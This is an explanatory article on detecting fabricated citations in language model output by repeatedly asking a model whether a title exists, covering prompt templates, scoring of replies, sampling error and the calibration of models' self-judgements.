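# Direct yes/no questions as a test for fabricated references in language model output

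## Fabricated references and the idea of asking the model

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce one when a user asks for sources. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for existing works on computer science topics, and one of the titles it returned was *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. *Introduction to Operations Research* is a real book, but the longer title is made up.

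One way to catch a fabricated reference is to ask the model, in a new conversation containing only the question, whether a work with that title exists. A single answer is weak evidence because the same model may answer differently the next time. The person checking therefore asks repeatedly (ten times in the 2023 experiments) and uses the share of "yes" answers, called the yes rate, as a score. They then flag titles with a low yes rate as probable fabrications.

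### How a model comes to cite a work that does not exist

A language model extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution fitted to a very large body of documents. It does not look up the works it cites. Citations have a very regular form, so a model can format one correctly whether or not the work exists. If a title occurs often in the training data, it is the most likely continuation, but if it occurs rarely, the probability spreads over many wordings that would suit the topic about equally well, and the model writes one of those.

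The fabricated references are what one would expect from this. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that many combined existing titles. "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", for instance, could combine a real title about access control for grid computing with another about access control in the cloud. Others followed a stock pattern, such as a survey of some topic, when no such survey existed.

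Some evidence also suggests that models invent these references afresh rather than repeat fakes already in circulation. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication. When the models also fabricated a reference, it was generally different from the published fake, with a mean title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with invention on the spot, though Topaz and colleagues caution that it does not establish a shared mechanism.

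### Invented works and real works with wrong details

A different fault is to cite a real work but get its details wrong. Topaz and colleagues sorted 24,518 responses by searching for each title in four bibliographic indexes. In 55.4%, the title matched no paper. Another 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, and 30.9% gave a real title with a working identifier (models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%). Even when the title was real and the identifier worked, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the correct first author and made up the coauthors.

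Fabricated references can be much less common than references with errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, counted 7.13% of 2,736 references as fabricated, but only 49.34% as free of errors. Asking whether a title exists can catch only the invented works, because "yes" is the correct answer for a real title even if the reference lists fictional coauthors.

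A working DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, does not show that the cited work exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations on mental health. It gave DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

How often current models fabricate references depends heavily on the model and the task. Topaz and colleagues measured rates from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the requests, to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time. None of the models had web search, and the prompt demanded a complete reference. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a more favorable analysis, reported by *Nature*, which concluded that newer models almost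 never attribute information to non-existent sources. That analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review. It reused prompts that had exposed fabrication in older models, and the difference in task may explain part of the disagreement.

### How many reach print

In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz recounts how an AI tool he was using to polish his own paper added a fake citation, which passed several layers of review before an editor caught it.

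Two audits in 2026 tried to measure how many such references get through. The larger one covered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the preprint repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. The researchers looked for references that matched no real publication, then used a regression to estimate the level of hallucinated citations in each repository, rather than in individual papers. Their estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932, which they call conservative. Hallucinated citations began to rise sharply in mid-2024 and had not levelled off by late 2025.

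Topaz's team at Columbia University published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, an article's number in the PubMed database, and left out the other 23%. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. Software compared the record for each identifier with the details in the citing paper. Mismatches went through a series of filters to remove false positives, and the team then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and as a reference error if it appeared there under a different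 identifier.

The count came to 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880 over the whole period. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from January and most of February 2026 it was one in 277. Press reports also give a rise from 4 to 57 per 10,000. The chart in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) shows that these figures are fake citations per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected was lower, about 36 per 10,000 in early 2026, because some papers contain several fabricated references. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

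These numbers may not be fully reliable. The team put its system's precision at 91%, so perhaps one in eleven flagged references is a false alarm. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

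The larger problem is probably undercounting, which precision doesn't measure. An invented work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the Columbia audit could detect one only if it carried the identifier of a real paper. Fabricated references with no identifier fell into the 23% that the team never checked. The audit of four repositories found hallucination rates in PubMed Central of 0.11% to 0.24% across most of the range of journal impact, or between one in 900 and one in 400 references. The Columbia figure for the end of 2025, when the problem was near its worst, was roughly one in 7,700. The comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ. Still, a gap of about ten times or more is hard to attribute to chance, so the count of 4,046 looks more like a minimum than an estimate of the total.

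The Columbia team has since run a similar check outside medicine. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports 1,135 fabricated references among 21.6 million in science, engineering and computing papers, or about one in 19,000. Two experts reviewed a sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8%. The check covered only references with a DOI, so the same reservation applies.

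Neither of the first two audits observed who or what invented a given reference. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the Columbia team allows that changes in indexing and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, may have contributed to the rise. Still, the timing points to language models, and the wider audit found higher rates in manuscripts whose wording showed signs of AI assistance.

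### Grounded titles and existing works

When someone asks a model whether a title exists, the model can answer only from what it learned in training, so we need to distinguish existence from grounding. A work exists if somebody wrote and published it. A title is grounded, for a given model, if it is based on something in that model's training data. Agrawal and colleagues based their study on grounding and defined hallucination as "fabricated text that has little or no grounding in the training data".

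Whether a title is grounded in a model's training data usually matches whether the paper exists, but the *Lancet* letter shows that it doesn't always. The letter appeared in May 2026, so its title is ungrounded for a model whose training data end in 2025, even though the letter exists. If the model answers "no", the answer fits its training data but is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues set such cases aside as quite rare. This was reasonable in their setting because they tested titles that the models had generated, and a model will seldom produce by chance the exact title of a paper missing from its training data. Someone checking the reference list of a new manuscript can't assume such cases are rare, because these lists tend to contain recent papers.

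A false statement can also be grounded in the training data if people repeat it often. The 2023 paper's example is the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Fabricated references are now becoming grounded in the same way. The audit of four repositories found a growing number of nonexistent works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A model trained on those papers has some grounding for the titles of these works.

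This also affects how researchers measure groundedness. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Agrawal and colleagues used web search as a stand-in and labelled a title grounded if Bing returned any result for the exact title. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of the titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. That was a sound shortcut in 2023, but by 2026 a match may be just the reference list of another paper that contains the same fabrication, and the person checking has to open the result to find out.

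### A test that needs only questions and answers

In a black-box test, the tester sends text to the model and examines only the text that comes back. There were two obvious alternatives in 2023. One was to look for signs of falsehood inside the model, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so outsiders studying the most widely used models had only their questions and the answers. The other was to consult a database. This works well for references, and Agrawal and colleagues concede that anyone who only wants to detect fabrications would do better with a publication index.

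They proposed references as a "model organism" for studying hallucination, like the fruit fly in biology, because references are easy to check. Most false claims that a model might make can't be checked against a catalogue. If a model's own answers could expose an invented title, the same approach might work on inventions that no database covers.

The idea of having a model judge its own answers came from earlier work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models assess answers to questions. One measure they used was P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true. Manakul and colleagues (2023) built SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's statements are consistent with its other responses. Agrawal and colleagues describe the queries in both papers as "direct true/false correctness queries" and adapted them to titles.

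A direct query is a yes/no question to a model about whether a given reference exists. The paper adds the indirect query, which asks an open question about a detail of the reference, such as who wrote it, in separate sessions so that the tester can compare the answers. The approach is based on police interviews, where detectives do better to question witnesses separately and ask each what the suspect was holding than to ask whether it was a gun. One example uses the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one session the model named Mark Braverman and three others as the authors, and in another it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, with no overlap between the two lists.

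The indirect query was based on the hypothesis that a model asked repeatedly about an invented title is more likely to keep answering "yes" than to keep giving the same authors. The results supported this more for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model than for GPT-4, where the plain yes/no question worked about as well as the indirect one.

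## Writing the question

Before asking a model about a reference, the person checking it has to decide how much of it to show, what to say about its origin, which answers to allow and whether to let the model search the web. These decisions affect both the accuracy of the answer and its meaning. Depending on the question, a "yes" may mean that every detail of the citation is right, or only that some work has this title.

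### Title or full citation

Agrawal and colleagues showed the models only titles. Titles vary less than author names, which can appear with or without initials, accents and middle names. They left questions about the year or venue for later work and noted that such questions are difficult because the same paper often appears in different years as a preprint, at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal.

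If the question contains only a title, "yes" means that some work has that title. This can be ambiguous, because several works may share a short, generic title, and a title may differ slightly from a real one. The four computer scientists who labelled titles by hand in the 2023 study accepted a near match if the difference looked like ordinary human error. In the examples they agreed on beforehand, a title that lacked the word "an" in its subtitle counted as grounded, but one that lacked the whole subtitle counted as hallucinated.

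A model has no such rule unless the question includes one. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes a checking routine for computing dissertations, gives a deliberately lenient sample prompt. It tells the model to search for each title, allowing for typos, subtitle differences and translations, and to report whether the match is exact or approximate.

The choice of noun can also affect the answer. A simplified illustration in the 2023 paper uses the wording "Is there a paper entitled", followed by the title. If the title belongs to a book, the literal answer is "no", even though the reference is real. Using "work" or "publication" instead avoids this problem.

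The alternative is to show the model the full citation. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave models a complete BibTeX entry, which has separate fields for title, authors, venue and so on. They divided validity into six checks: whether the DOI works, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the fields are complete, and the databases agree. A "yes" is correct only if the entry passes all six, so a "no" doesn't show which check failed. Researchers and publishers also disagree about whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue is a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues rescored the entries that describe a real work inaccurately, a different checking tool ranked first.

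Many citation errors can't be seen in the title, which is a reason to ask about the full citation. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) examined 423 faulty citations from real papers and traced 252 of them to a particular work. In 185 of the 252, only the author names were wrong, so a question about the title alone would miss the error.

But showing the model the authors doesn't guarantee that it will check them. One of the citations gave the title of a real paper, *ATOM3D: Tasks on Molecules in Three Dimensions*, and listed ten authors. The paper has 13 authors, and seven of the ten listed are not among them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working without web search, accepted the citation and stated that the author list matched.

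Identifiers are a poor addition to the question, because a model without web search can't look them up. Of the citations that Tong and colleagues could not trace to any work, 35 had a working arXiv identifier, but none of these identifiers led to a paper with the cited title.

Asking about the title alone is better for finding invented works, because the model then has only one thing to get right or wrong. The other details in the reference need a separate check, preferably against a catalogue record.

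### The three templates from 2023

A template is a fixed wording of the question into which the tester inserts each title. Agrawal and colleagues used three, labelled DQ1, DQ2 and DQ3 (DQ for "direct query"). The templates differ in the information they include about where the title came from.

With DQ1, the tester asks outright whether the reference exists. It is the shortest of the three questions and doesn't say where the title came from. According to Agrawal and colleagues, its weakness is that some chatbots strongly favour one answer when a question comes without context.

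DQ2 adds that context by presenting the title as the output of a language model or assistant. The tester conveys this through a short dialogue instead of stating it. In the dialogue, someone requests a reference, the assistant replies with the title, and the question about existence follows. The session is still fresh because the tester wrote the whole exchange, but the model receives the title as if it were its own earlier answer. This could lead the model to confirm the answer or to treat the question as a hint that something is wrong with it.

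DQ3 adds the other titles from the same generated list. Kadavath and colleagues had recommended giving a model alternatives to compare before it judges one of them, and Agrawal and colleagues adapted the idea to references.

The paper's illustration of how they collected titles supplies a list to try this on. Asked for five existing references on planning and scheduling in artificial intelligence, a model began with two standard textbooks, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice*. Suppose that the tester wants to check the fourth title on the list, *AI Planning, Scheduling, and Constraint Satisfaction: From theory to practice*. In paraphrase, the three templates give the following questions:

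| Template | What the model receives | What "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| DQ1 | Does the reference "AI Planning, Scheduling, and Constraint Satisfaction: From theory to practice" exist? Answer yes or no. | A work with this title exists. |
| DQ2 | A staged request for a reference, with the title as the assistant's reply, and then: Does the reference above exist? Answer yes or no. | The reference that the assistant has just given is genuine. |
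| DQ3 | A statement that a language model generated the titles, all five titles, and then: Does the reference with title number 4 exist? Answer yes or no. | This item on a machine-generated list is genuine. |

Anyone repeating the 2023 experiment should copy the exact prompts from the code Agrawal and colleagues published, because small differences in wording can change the answers.

The list in DQ3 may help a model identify the fourth title as a fabricated variation on a real one, because its ending, "From theory to practice", is close to the subtitle of the textbook two places above it. But the textbooks could also make the whole list look trustworthy. The yes rate therefore depends partly on the neighbouring titles, and the same title could get a different score in a different list. A tester who uses DQ3 has to keep the list and its order unchanged across repetitions.

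The model's answer about the same title can differ between templates. In the sample answers that Agrawal and colleagues print for one title, the model answers "no" under DQ2 and "yes" under DQ3. These two answers are only an illustration, since the model might have answered differently on another attempt.

DQ1 is the natural choice for most people checking a manuscript. DQ2 and DQ3 suited the 2023 study because language models had generated all the titles. An editor usually doesn't know who or what wrote a reference list, so using DQ2 or DQ3 would mean telling the model something that may be false and may also suggest an answer.

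### Which answers to allow

If the model may answer only "yes" or "no", the tester can count the answers easily, but a "no" can mean either that the model has information suggesting no such work was published or that it has no information about the title. An obscure but real paper can get a "no" for the second reason.

A third option such as "uncertain" would in principle separate the two, but models may hardly use it. Kim and colleagues allowed it, and the twelve language models they tested without tools still gave a definite verdict on at least 97% of the entries. The models abstained more when the prompt mentioned their training cutoff, the date their training data ends. This reduced false alarms about recent papers, but mostly because the models abstained on them.

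Anyone who allows "uncertain" as an answer also has to decide how to score it. Kim and colleagues' own checking program, which compares entries with databases, could not classify 14% of the entries. From the same output, the program's detection rate for faulty citations is 82.0% if those entries count as valid and 99.2% if they are left out. An "uncertain" answer is therefore most useful as a signal to look the title up, with the number of such answers reported next to the score.

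A prompt can also deal with doubt by prescribing a default answer. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, includes a prompt for checking references in mathematical reasoning written by models. The checking model must search the web and then return only "true" or "false". "True" means that the reference is probably fabricated, so it corresponds to "no" when the question is whether a work exists. The model must also return "false" if the evidence is ambiguous or the text is not really a reference. This default suits a project meant to collect only clear fabrications, but it means that a "false" result is not evidence that the work exists.

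The tester can also ask for an explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. When Agrawal and colleagues had a model compare two author lists, they asked for a number and then a justification, so the justification could not have affected the number.

Reasoning before the answer gives the model a chance to recall something specific, such as who wrote the work or where it appeared, but it also takes longer and can make the answer harder to extract. Kim and colleagues recorded a median of about 19 seconds per entry for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for models that answered directly. A program that looks for the word "yes" anywhere in a reply may find it in the middle of an argument that ends in "no", so if the tester wants reasoning, the final answer should be on its own line.

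Many current models reason before they reply, even if the tester requests only one word. The tester should record the reasoning setting, because the visible answer looks like a 2023 chatbot's but the model has produced it differently. An explanation does not prove that the model has checked anything, as the mistaken statement about the ATOM3D authors shows.

### The session and web search

The tester should start a new session each time they ask the question. If they ask ten times in one conversation, the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, so ten identical answers may provide little more evidence than one. The conversation in which the model produced the reference is even less suitable, because it also contains the user's request and the model's original claim. In a chatbot app, the tester should also turn off any memory of earlier conversations.

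For the same reason, it is safer to ask about one title per message than to list many. The sample prompt in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* covers a whole list of citations at once, which saves a lecturer time, but it also requires a source and a link for every citation the model reports as existing, so a person can verify each result. A yes rate provides no such links, and its value depends on the answers being independent.

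Whether the model can search the web affects the test more than the wording of the question does. Without search, "yes" reflects what the model retained from training, whereas a model with search says "yes" because it found something it accepted as evidence. The second answer is often better evidence, but its reliability depends on the page the model found.

Tong and colleagues describe a citation to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" whose identifier belongs to an unrelated paper. They found no catalogue record with that title, but web pages repeat the citation. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it both with and without web search, so turning search off would not have helped. A multi-step checking system running on the same model also accepted it, and cited a page that reproduced the title and authors.

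"No" also means something different when the model can search databases. Kim and colleagues noticed that such a model tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found no match. "No" then means that one search failed, which can happen with a real work if the database doesn't cover it.

A tester who wants a yes rate should switch search off. This is easiest through a provider's programming interface, where the tester controls which tools the model can use, whereas a chatbot app may search on its own. If search is available and the tester only wants to know whether a work exists, asking for a link to the publisher's page or a catalogue record and opening it makes more sense than collecting repeated yes/no answers. Asking for a link with search off is a bad idea because the model may invent the link too.

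### Which model to ask

Agrawal and colleagues always put the question to the model that had generated the title, because they wanted to test whether a model could identify references it had made up. A "yes" in their experiments concerns that model's training data.

The person checking a manuscript has a different aim and often can't identify the model that wrote a reference, if any model did. They can choose whichever model does best on titles they already know to be real or fabricated. The choice matters because the share of correct citations wrongly flagged ranged from 5% to 70% among the twelve language models that Kim and colleagues tested without tools. A late training cutoff also helps, because most models tended to flag papers that appeared after their cutoff.

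Asking a different model removes one possible source of error, a model's tendency to favour titles it would have produced itself. The second model's answer isn't necessarily independent evidence, though, since both models may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

Model updates and confidentiality can also affect the choice. Providers update hosted models, so a score obtained in May may not hold in September, and Kim and colleagues treat their results for such models as dated snapshots. A manuscript under review may be confidential. Tong and colleagues point out that a model running on the reviewer's own hardware keeps the text local, though any web searches still go to outside services.

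### A specification to copy

The following version is for someone who wants to find invented works in a reference list of unknown origin. It keeps the plain approach of DQ1 but specifies what counts as a match:

> Is there a published work (an article, book, report, thesis or other publication) with the exact title "TITLE"? Ignore differences in capital letters and punctuation. Answer with one word: yes or no.

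- **Title:** Replace TITLE with the full title and subtitle, copied from the reference list without corrections. Leave out the authors, year, venue and DOI.
- **Session:** Start a new session for every question, with one title in each and no stored memory. Use the same system instructions throughout, or none.
- **Tools:** Turn off web search, database access and file access.
- **Model:** Use one model version for the whole list. Write down its exact name, its training cutoff, the reasoning setting and the date of the test.
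- **Repetition:** Ask about each title ten times, at temperature 1 if the provider offers that setting (temperature controls how much the answers vary). Save every reply in full, including empty replies and refusals.
- **Recent works:** Look up any reference dated after the training cutoff, or in the months just before it, in a catalogue instead.
- **Control titles:** Put the same question, with the same settings, to titles already known to be real or invented. If the wording changes, run these again.
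- **Details:** Check the authors, year, venue and DOI against a catalogue record, even if every answer about the title was "yes".

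## Turning repeated answers into a probability

To calculate the yes rate for a title, the tester reduces each reply to "yes" or "no" and divides the number of "yes" replies by *j*, the number of sessions. Agrawal and colleagues set *j* to 10 and sampled the replies at temperature 1. Seven "yes" replies out of ten give a yes rate of 0.7, which estimates *p*, the probability that the model answers "yes" to this question about this title. The yes rate alone isn't enough to calculate the probability that the work exists.

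### Temperature

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.69, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.55. At temperature 0, every reply is "yes", so asking ten times gives no more information than asking once. Agrawal and colleagues used temperature 0 only when they took a single answer, because they wanted the model's top pick. The disadvantage is that a title with a 51% chance of "yes" gets the same result as one with a 99% chance.

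Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, because this can change the result as well as the noise. He imagines a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to one across the questions. At temperature 1, the average score is two thirds. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half, and the average rises to three quarters.

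### Replies that are neither yes nor no

Agrawal and colleagues counted a reply as "yes" if it contained the word "yes", and treated everything else as "no", including empty and invalid replies. This works if the model answers in one word, but not if it hedges or refuses, as these made-up replies show:

| Reply | Counted as | What the reply means |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't say yes without checking a database." | yes | undecided |
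| "Yes, I think so, but I may be wrong." | yes | a weak yes |
| "This paper exists." | no | yes |
| "I'm unable to verify references." | no | a refusal |

A program that looks for the letters "yes" instead of the whole word will also find them in "Bayesian", so if the model repeats a title containing that word, the program counts even a clear "no" as "yes".

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scored unclear replies midway between "yes" and "no". To check a sentence written by a model, they had the model write up to 20 more passages on the same subject, then asked a model whether each passage supported the sentence. "Yes" scored 0, "no" scored 1 and anything else scored 0.5, and they averaged these values to score the sentence. Unlike a high yes rate, a high score suggests a fabrication. In their early trials GPT-3 answered "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, so the 0.5 value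 made little difference.

The way refusals are counted can make a large difference when a model refuses often. Suppose a model answers "yes" six times and "no" once, and refuses three times. The 2023 rule gives a yes rate of 0.6. Counting each refusal as half a "yes" gives 0.75, and leaving the refusals out gives 0.86. If the cut-off is 0.7, only the 2023 rule flags the title.

The best rule for scoring refusals depends on why the model refuses. Counting refusals as "no" helps to catch fabrications if the model refuses more often for invented titles than for real ones. If it refuses equally often for both, this rule mainly produces false alarms. The tester can check by counting refusals for the control titles, and should then choose one rule before scoring the reference list.

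### How far off ten answers can be

Even if the tester reads every reply correctly, the yes rate will usually differ somewhat from *p* by chance. To see by how much, count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The variance of a single reply is then *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent replies add up, so the number of "yes" replies has variance *jp*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *j* divides its variance by *j*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*j*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the yes rate and *p*:

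standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*j*)

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.16 for ten answers and 0.05 for a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

Because the tester doesn't know *p*, they have to use the observed yes rate in its place. This goes wrong at the extremes. If all ten replies are "yes", the formula gives an error of zero, as if ten answers had settled the matter. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares methods for calculating error margins in small tests of language models and recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for *p*, and it has a sensible width even when all the answers agree. These are the 95% intervals for four yes rates:

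| Yes rate | Interval with 10 answers | Interval with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% to 76% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 49% to 94% | 71% to 87% |
| 90% | 60% to 98% | 83% to 94% |
| 100% | 72% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

With ten answers, then, the tester can't reliably distinguish a title that scores 0.5 from one that scores 0.8.

Ten answers also allow only eleven scores, so many titles in a long list will tie. A title with *p* = 0.99 gets ten "yes" replies out of ten about 90% of the time, but one with *p* = 0.9 does so 35% of the time. When both get a perfect score, no cut-off can separate them. Agrawal and colleagues also averaged the yes rates from their three templates, which allows 31 scores but mixes answers to three different questions.

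Whether it is worth asking more than ten times depends on how much *p* differs between titles. Miller considers a case in which *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applied to titles, his figures imply that chance accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores with one answer per title, about a sixth with ten answers and 2% with a hundred. Ten answers are therefore usually enough to put a long list in rough order. Manakul and colleagues also found diminishing returns with their method, where using 20 extra passages instead of 4 raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.76 to 0.78.

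When the tester averages over many titles, for instance to find the typical yes rate for invented ones, adding titles helps more than adding repetitions. Answers about the same title share the same *p*, so ten answers about each of 50 titles are not 500 independent observations. Miller recommends computing a score for each title first, then the standard error across titles.

### Repetition removes noise but not bias

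Suppose a model says "yes" to a particular invented title 90% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 10% chance of getting a "no" and catching the fabrication. If they ask ten times and flag the title when at most half the answers are "yes", the chance of catching it falls to about one in 600. With a hundred answers, the yes rate will almost certainly be between 80% and 100%. Asking more times gives the tester a more precise estimate of *p*, but it doesn't help them catch this fabrication, because *p* is high even though the title doesn't exist.

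Repeating the question helps when the model usually gives the right answer and is sometimes wrong by chance. If it usually gives the wrong answer, repetition makes the error more consistent, so a narrow interval does not show whether the model is right.

### Reading the probability directly

If the model's answer is a single token, the tester may not need to sample at all. The model has computed a probability for each possible first token, and some programming interfaces return the highest of these. The tester can then calculate the score from one query:

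score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, the score is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6. Ten sampled answers would estimate this value with a standard error of about 0.15, whereas the token probabilities give it without sampling error and produce far fewer ties. Miller recommends token probabilities over repeated sampling wherever they are available and the model doesn't reason before it answers.

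The same answer can correspond to several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) dealt with this by adding up the probabilities of the common variants of "True" and of "False" before comparing the two totals.

The tester should also check how much probability went to tokens other than "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, but the model begins 96% of its replies with something else, perhaps the "I" of "I can't verify this". The score then describes only the other 4% of replies, which may not be typical.

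Models that reason before answering cause a bigger problem, because their first token is not the answer. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which tests confidence measures on models that process images as well as text, reports that some replies begin with formatting and others with a special token that opens the reasoning. Its workaround is to find the last "true" or "false" in the reply and read the probability at that position.

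This finds the right token, but its probability depends on the reasoning that came before it. If the model has just written that it can't recall any such book, it will almost certainly write "no" next. In another session it might reason differently and be just as certain to write "yes". To estimate *p*, the tester has to average over different lines of reasoning, which means sampling again. Sampling is also necessary if the provider doesn't release token probabilities, as was the case for ChatGPT when Manakul and colleagues wrote their paper.

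### P(True) and the 2022 experiments

The best-known use of token probabilities for self-assessment comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) was the probability the model gave to option A. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and text completion.

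P(True) is calibrated if about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The largest model tested was well calibrated when it judged ready-made answers from multiple-choice tests, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples made calibration reasonably good but did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. A score can therefore rank answers correctly even if its values are wrong as probabilities, and a tester who just wants to sort titles needs only the ranking.

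The model also performed better when the prompt included several of its own answers before the one it had to judge. In the paper's example, the prompt contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", then five sampled answers, including Thomas Jefferson twice, and then a question about whether James Monroe is correct. Including the samples helped on all the tasks with short answers, but less on those with long ones. The DQ3 template is based on the same idea, although all five titles on a list may exist, while only one person was the third president.

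Kadavath and colleagues also studied a model trained with human feedback to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but recalculating them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.9 becomes 0.71. This corrects overconfidence but not a tendency to say "yes". It moves every score towards 0.5 without taking any across it, so an invented title with a score of 0.9 still looks more likely real than not. It also leaves the ranking of titles unchanged.

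### What later work found about calibration

Research from 2025 and 2026 is less encouraging about these self-judgements. One recurring problem is that the scores cluster at the top of the scale. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many models gave almost every answer to science questions a P(True) near 1. The scores had no meaningful correlation with correctness.

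*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports the same crowding when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to trivia questions. Many wrong answers received the highest scores, so any cut-off that accepted a reasonable share of the correct answers also accepted about 24% of the wrong ones.

Researchers suspected that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. In their illustration, a model that has no information about a man called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten competing answers to each of 1,000 questions. At most one answer to each question could be right, so the confidences should have added up to no more than 100%. They often added up to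 more, and the average total was higher for questions that the model had answered wrongly. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes the same tendency to affirm any answer shown.

Both papers correct for this bias by comparing the model's confidence in an answer with its confidence in the alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combined this correction with a measure of how often the model repeats its answer when asked again. The combination performed better with ten queries than agreement alone did with a hundred, which supports the point that more sampling can't remove a bias. The correction doesn't transfer directly to references, because two similar titles can both be real. But a model has little information about an obscure title, so its tendency to accept such claims is likely to matter.

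Results on ranking are mixed. The usual measure is the AUC, which in these studies is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) in three models that answered questions about tables. For one of them, a Gemini model, asking for a confidence level gave a much higher AUC of 0.81.

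Phalod compared self-checks with a simpler score based on the probability the model originally assigned to its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, the self-check raised the AUC of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.67. Two other models did worse on TruthfulQA with the self-check than with the simpler score, and one of them, TinyLlama, fell to 0.36, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Rewording the self-check raised the AUC of a smaller Qwen model from 0.55 to 0.62. All of these were small open models, so the figures may not apply to the large commercial ones that most testers use.

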